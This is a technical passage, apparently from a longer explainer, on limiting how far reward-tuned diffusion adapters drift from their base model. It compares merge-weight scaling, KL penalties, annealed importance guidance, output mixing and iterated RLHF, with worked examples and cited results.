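Jena and colleagues found that scaling tended to give a better trade-off than a KL penalty among models trained on PickScore, but the penalty seemed better among models trained on HPSv2. The HPSv2 finding doesn't necessarily contradict Clark and colleagues' result, even though both teams trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2, because Clark and colleagues measured a second preference score while Jena and colleagues measured diversity. A penalty may preserve more diversity, while scaling may preserve more of what PickScore measures.

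It still makes sense to try scaling first, because it takes much less compute. A KL penalty is worth trying when the outputs lack variety at every merge weight that visibly improves them. A developer can also combine the two by scaling an adapter that was trained with a moderate penalty.

### Annealed importance guidance

Scaling the adapter and adding a KL penalty both limit how far the tuned model departs from the base model throughout sampling, even though early steps determine the kind of image and late steps fill in detail.

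A toy case shows why. Suppose the only possible images are the numbers −1 and 1, equally likely, and the sampler currently holds the noisy value 0.5. That value is a times the image plus noise with variance 1 − a². The chance that the image is 1 is then

σ( a / (1 − a²) )

with σ for the logistic function. Early on, when a is 0.1, the chance is 53 per cent, so almost nothing has been decided. It is 80 per cent at a = 0.7 and over 99.9 per cent at a = 0.95. If a tuned model favours one kind of image, it can remove the others only while the choice is still open.

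Annealed importance guidance, which Jena and colleagues propose, therefore follows the base model early and the tuned model late. At noise level t it uses

prediction = γ(t) × base prediction + (1 − γ(t)) × tuned prediction

where γ falls from 1 in pure noise to 0 at the finished image. In terms of a weight, w(t) = 1 − γ(t) rises from 0 to 1 during sampling. The name comes from annealed importance sampling, a statistical method that moves from an easy distribution to a difficult one through a series of mixtures.

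The late steps can apply the tuned model's full style. Jena and colleagues consider this important because the base model's style may differ from what people prefer, and staying close to the base style until the end would then reduce quality. The user can also try different curves for γ without retraining.

They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, each trained once on PickScore and once on HPSv2, and compared it with a range of KL penalties and merge weights. On the models trained on PickScore, it gave more diversity for the same reward than either alternative, by several diversity measures. On the models trained on HPSv2, its advantage was smaller. These comparisons used the training reward, so they show how much diversity each method keeps but not whether a higher reward meant better images.

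In a separate check of CLIP similarity between prompt and image, annealed importance guidance scored higher than scaling overall but slightly lower on prompts for photographs. Reward tuning had made the images more cartoonish, and annealed importance guidance keeps more of that style than scaling does.

In the user study, 36 people cast more than 1,500 votes. They compared sets of images that each model generated from the same prompt and starting noise, judging quality, diversity and faithfulness to the prompt. The voters strongly favoured annealed importance guidance for diversity and quality, without a loss of faithfulness. A few people voted far more often than others, but giving everyone equal influence did not change the pattern much. The study compared the method with the tuned model without regularisation, so the votes cannot show whether people would prefer it to the same adapter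 at w = 0.5.

The method also assumes that each composition from the base model has a high-scoring version nearby. That is plausible for changes of style, but if the base model has already placed three cats where the prompt asked for four, a tuned model that takes over late will probably not add the fourth. Jena and colleagues make the same point about counts and spatial relations, and they found no significant improvement in prompt-following.

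### Switching the adapter on or off part-way

A simpler schedule uses the adapter in some steps and the base model alone in the others. Clark and colleagues tried this to find out when during sampling their adapters act. Out of 50 steps, they used the adapter in only the last or only the first 2, 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40.

Clark and colleagues found that the adapter had to be on for at least the last 10 to 20 steps to change the images substantially, and that using it early also helped. They judged how much individual images improved, not how varied a set of images was. Early use can improve each image while making the set less varied, so their result need not conflict with the case for following the base model early.

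Switching needs only one prediction per step, so the model runs at normal speed. Changing the merge weight gradually across steps also keeps normal speed, provided that the adapter stays separate from the model. This is especially easy in Wan2.2, because its early-step and late-step adapters already have separate weights. For an adapter that narrows the range of compositions, it would be reasonable to include weights of 0.2 for the high-noise network and 0.7 for the low-noise one in a sweep. A higher weight for the high-noise network would suit an adapter that arranges objects well but adds harsh texture.

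### Output mixing as a change of penalty

Output mixing keeps a fixed weight but applies it to the predictions instead of the parameters. Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, use

mixed prediction = (1 − w) × base prediction + w × tuned prediction

at every step. They call this reinforcement learning guidance, after the guidance that combines predictions with and without the prompt.

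The weight has a clear meaning if training with a KL penalty of strength β reached the optimum that Deng and colleagues describe:

π(x) ∝ π0(x) exp(r(x)/β)

A geometric mix multiplies powers of the two distributions. Substituting the formula for π gives

π0(x)^(1−w) × π(x)^w ∝ π0(x) exp(w r(x)/β) = π0(x) exp( r(x) / (β/w) )

This is exactly the optimum for a penalty of β/w, so w = 0.5 doubles the original penalty and w = 2 halves it. This result concerns the model's outputs, whereas the quadratic-penalty argument for scaling concerned the distance between model weights.

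The earlier example had three images that the base model produces equally often, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5. If training used β = 0.1, mixing gives these shares:

| w | Penalty β/w | Reward 1.0 | Reward 0.9 | Reward 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no reward tuning | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 59% | 36% | 5% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 73% | 27% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 88% | 12% | under 0.01% |

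Variety returns slowly as the weight falls. At w = 0.5 the third image is still rare, and it regains most of its share only near w = 0. If training had pushed its probability to zero, no positive weight would restore it, since any positive power of zero is zero. An adapter trained without a penalty may come close to this case, and β/w is then of little use because training had no β.

### Why mixing predictions is only approximate

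The formula mixes distributions of finished images, but the sampler works with noisy images. At each noise level, it needs the prediction for the distribution produced by mixing first and then adding noise. Mixing the two predictions corresponds to adding noise first and then mixing, which gives a different result.

Suppose the base model's output is a single number with mean 0 and variance 1, and tuning has reduced the variance to 0.25. Both distributions are normal. A geometric mix at w = 0.5 averages the inverses of the variances, which gives 2.5, or a variance of 0.4. Adding noise of variance 1 then raises the variance to 1.4. Adding the noise before mixing instead gives variances of 2 and 1.25, and their mix has a variance of 1.54. A deterministic sampler that follows the mixed predictions from pure noise ends with a variance of 0.5 instead of 0.4. This error disappears when tuning only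 shifts the mean.

Jin and colleagues accept this limitation and also note that GRPO's optimum doesn't have the exponential form the derivation needs. They checked the formula on a small model whose outputs are single numbers in two normal clusters, using a linear reward. The sampled distributions closely matched the predicted ones. This was a favourable test, because a linear reward shifts each cluster without changing its width.

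Cheng, Doudi and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Blend*, reach the same mixing rule by another route. The exact correction to the base model's prediction depends on

log of the average of exp(r/β)

over all the finished images that the current noisy image could become. They replace this with the average of r/β. The replacement is proportional to 1/β, so the correction from one tuned model can simply be multiplied by w to imitate another penalty.

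The bound on the error becomes small when the final reward can already be predicted from the noisy image, which happens late in sampling. It grows when β is very small. Mixing is therefore least reliable in the early steps and for models trained with almost no penalty.

### When merging gives the same result as mixing

Merging is a further approximation. Let f(w) be the network's prediction with the adapter merged at weight w. Expanding it around the base model gives

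f(w) ≈ f(0) + w D + ½ w² C

where D is the linear effect of the update and C the curvature. Output mixing draws a straight line between f(0) and f(1), which gives f(0) + w D + ½ w C. The difference between the merged and mixed predictions is

−½ w (1 − w) C

If the network is nearly linear in the update, C is small and the merged model behaves almost the same as the mix but uses less compute. Between 0 and 1, the two differ most at w = 0.5. Above 1, the gap grows quickly. It is three times as large at w = 1.5 as at w = 0.5, and eight times as large at w = 2. Results for mixing at high weights therefore may not hold for merging.

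A developer can measure the gap before paying for a second pass. On a few prompts and noise levels, with the same noisy images as input, the ratio to compute is

‖merged − mixed‖ / ‖tuned − base‖

where each term is a prediction. If the ratio is a few per cent, mixing is unlikely to be worth the cost. A ratio of a third would justify a comparison of finished images, because small differences can accumulate over the steps.

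### Results of reinforcement learning guidance

Jin and colleagues applied the method to models trained with several algorithms, mostly at weights above 1. They saw the clearest trade-off in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after it was trained to produce legible lettering.

| w | Text accuracy | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.543 | 5.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.785 | 5.28 |
| 0.6 | 0.838 | 5.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.886 | 5.20 |
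| 1.6 | 0.910 | 5.13 |
| 2.8 | 0.930 | 5.00 |

At w = 0.6, the mix keeps 86 per cent of the accuracy gain and has 75 per cent of the aesthetic loss. Raising w from 1.0 to 2.8 adds only 0.044 to the accuracy, compared with 0.343 from the original training. Although Jin and colleagues describe the gain at 2.8 as having little impact on aesthetics, this increase in w doubles the aesthetic loss.

The gains above w = 1 were small on most other tasks. The GenEval score of a model trained for object placement rose from 93.2 to 94.35 per cent at w = 1.4 and then fell to 94.25. For a Stable Diffusion 3.5 model trained on human preferences, PickScore rose from 23.29 at w = 1 to 23.58 at w = 2.2, while ImageReward fell from 1.40 to 1.39. When a higher weight improves one preference score but not another, developers have reason to be suspicious of it.

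The formula's prediction that a larger w never reduces the average training reward did not hold in one experiment. In a model trained to produce images that are hard to compress, the compression measure rose from 1.35 at w = 1 to 1.43 at w = 1.6, then fell to 1.37 at w = 3. Either the training had not reached its optimum or the approximation was no longer accurate. Mixed weights therefore need a sweep as much as merged ones do.

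All these results come from automatic scores, and the main experiments compare different values of w with each other. These experiments do not establish that mixing beats merging at the same weight.

### Diffusion Blend against averaged weights

Cheng and colleagues provide that missing comparison, though for two tuned models instead of a tuned model and its base. They trained one copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward, used as a measure of prompt-following, and another on VILA, an aesthetic score. The training set had only 25 prompts about coloured objects, and the test used 1,000 similar ones. The table gives the scores when both rewards count equally.

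| Method | ImageReward | VILA, rescaled | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.22 | −0.14 | 5.46 |
| Averaged weights | −0.12 | −0.04 | 5.46 |
| Mixed predictions | 0.27 | 0.21 | 11.11 |
| One adapter drawn at random per step | 0.31 | 0.14 | 5.64 |
| New training on both rewards | 0.34 | 0.14 | 5.46 |

Mixing the predictions gained about four times as much as averaging the weights, and on average it matched a model trained on both rewards. The two methods would have scored similarly if the networks had been nearly linear in their updates, so the gap indicates that they were not.

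Part of the gap may come from how the adapters were averaged. With one adapter weighted at 0.8, averaging kept 68 per cent of the ImageReward gain or 61 per cent of the VILA gain, depending on the adapter. Both figures are close to 64 per cent (0.8²), the share expected from averaging the thin matrices instead of the full updates. Curvature in the network could produce the same pattern, and the scores alone are not enough to separate the two causes. The mixed model also did better on the more varied GenEval prompts, after training on 550 of them.

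Cheng and colleagues tested the penalty formula directly on a tuned model and its base. They trained one model on ImageReward with β = 0.1, mixed it with the base at several weights, and trained new models at the corresponding penalties. The average ImageReward of the mixes closely matched that of the retrained models. This supports mixing instead of searching over KL penalties, at least on simple prompts. It does not show which penalty people would prefer, because ImageReward was also the training reward.

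Their random method avoids the second pass by drawing one adapter at each sampling step, with probabilities equal to the weights, and using only that adapter. Over many small steps, the random choices average out to the mixed prediction. Cheng and colleagues do not use this method for mixing with the base model, since a weight above 1 would give the base a negative probability. For weights between 0 and 1, both probabilities are valid, so the developer could switch the adapter on at each step with probability w. That variant would need its own test, particularly with samplers that take few steps, because the random choices would average out less.

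### Mixing language models token by token

In language models, the corresponding method is decoding-time realignment, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024 and which Cheng and colleagues cite as an inspiration. It runs the base and tuned models on the same text and combines their logits, the raw scores that become token probabilities:

mixed logits = (1 − w) × base logits + w × tuned logits

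This is a geometric mix of the two models' probabilities for the next token. In the earlier yes-or-no example, with "yes" at 50 per cent before tuning and 90 per cent after, w = 0.5 gives 75 per cent. For a one-token answer, the penalty formula is exact if the tuned model is at its optimum.

For longer answers, the method is approximate because it rescales the probabilities to add up to one at every token. In the yes-or-no case, the mixed probabilities add up to only 0.89 before rescaling. A mix of whole answers would use that shortfall to lower the probability of any opening that leads to such a disagreement. The token-by-token method can't do this because it has already chosen the opening when it reaches the disagreement.

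Unlike diffusion models, language models have no noise levels, so the sampler makes no noise-related error. The models must share a vocabulary, which an adapter and its base model always do.

### The cost of a second pass

Mixing needs a prediction from each model at every step, which roughly doubles the computation. In Cheng and colleagues' test, it added 5.65 seconds per image. An adapter adds much less memory than a second full model because both passes can share the base weights. Annealed importance guidance requires similar computation, except in steps where γ is exactly 0 or 1 and only one pass is needed.

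Whether this extra compute is worthwhile depends on how many images the model will make. At 5.65 extra seconds per image, about 20,000 images add up to 32 GPU-hours, the compute for another training run. The comparison is rough because the training runs and the timings used different models and possibly different hardware. A service that generates millions of images would do better to run the extra training, while a research tool with a few hundred users might never make enough images to justify it.

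Mixing can also help choose the penalty for a new training run. The developer tries several weights on held-out prompts and, if w = 0.5 works best, trains one new model with the penalty doubled. This replaces a series of training runs with one, and the finished model runs at full speed. The new model still needs a final test because the formula is approximate and another run can learn different errors.

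Other methods that act during sampling can be much slower. In the same test, following the reward model's gradient at each step took 122 seconds per image, and a search that repeatedly generated and scored 20 candidates took 185 seconds.

### Interpolating and training again

Neither scaling nor mixing will correct errors in the reward model. Iterated training is meant to correct them by collecting new preferences on the tuned model's outputs, retraining the reward model on those preferences, and tuning the language model again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied how over-optimisation changes over four such rounds.

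As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a large reward model replaced human labellers. It had 7 billion parameters and labelled answers to 1,000 instructions per round. The smaller reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters, and the language model trained with them had 410 million.

Each new round could start from the original model or from an interpolated model that keeps a fraction η of the last round's weight change. With interpolation, η acts as the merge weight for the last round, and setting η = 1 continues from the latest model.

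Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but some remained after the fourth, and most methods gained little after the third. Keeping the preference data from all earlier rounds helped most. Going back to the original model was robust, but it limited how far the language model could improve. With the other starting points, including interpolation, the model often failed to recover from over-optimisation in an early round.

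Interpolation may explain this. Suppose the first round adds a harmful change d to the weights, and η is 0.5. The second round then starts with half of d. If training neither strengthens nor removes that half, it is still there at the end of the round, so the average of the starting and final weights contains it too. The third round and every later one therefore also start with half of d. The KL penalty does not help remove it, because Wolf and colleagues measure the penalty from the interpolated start, which already contains it.

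These experiments used small language models and simulated judges, and larger models may recover more easily. WARP also trains again from interpolated models and reported gains, but it measured them with a reward model's score, which can miss this kind of damage. For now, the safer way to use new preference data is to add it to the old data, retrain the reward model and restart from the base model. Interpolation makes more sense when the partly merged model has already done well on held-out evaluation.

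### Which option is worth its cost?

| Option | Extra cost | When it is worth it |
|---|---|---|
| One merge weight | Judging outputs at a few weights | As the first attempt for almost any adapter |
| Earlier checkpoint | Judging more adapters | When late training added faults and the developer saved checkpoints |
| KL penalty in training | One training run per strength | When variety is poor at every useful weight and the model will generate enough output to repay the training |
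| Different merge weights for early and late steps | A larger sweep, but no second pass | When the adapter improves either style or composition and harms the other |
| Annealed importance guidance | A second pass in most steps | When the reward mainly changes style and users want varied images |
| Output mixing | A second pass in every step | When users need an adjustable strength and merging behaves differently from mixing, or as a search before retraining |
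| New preferences and another round of training | Human judgements, a new reward model and a training run | When errors in the reward model are the main problem |
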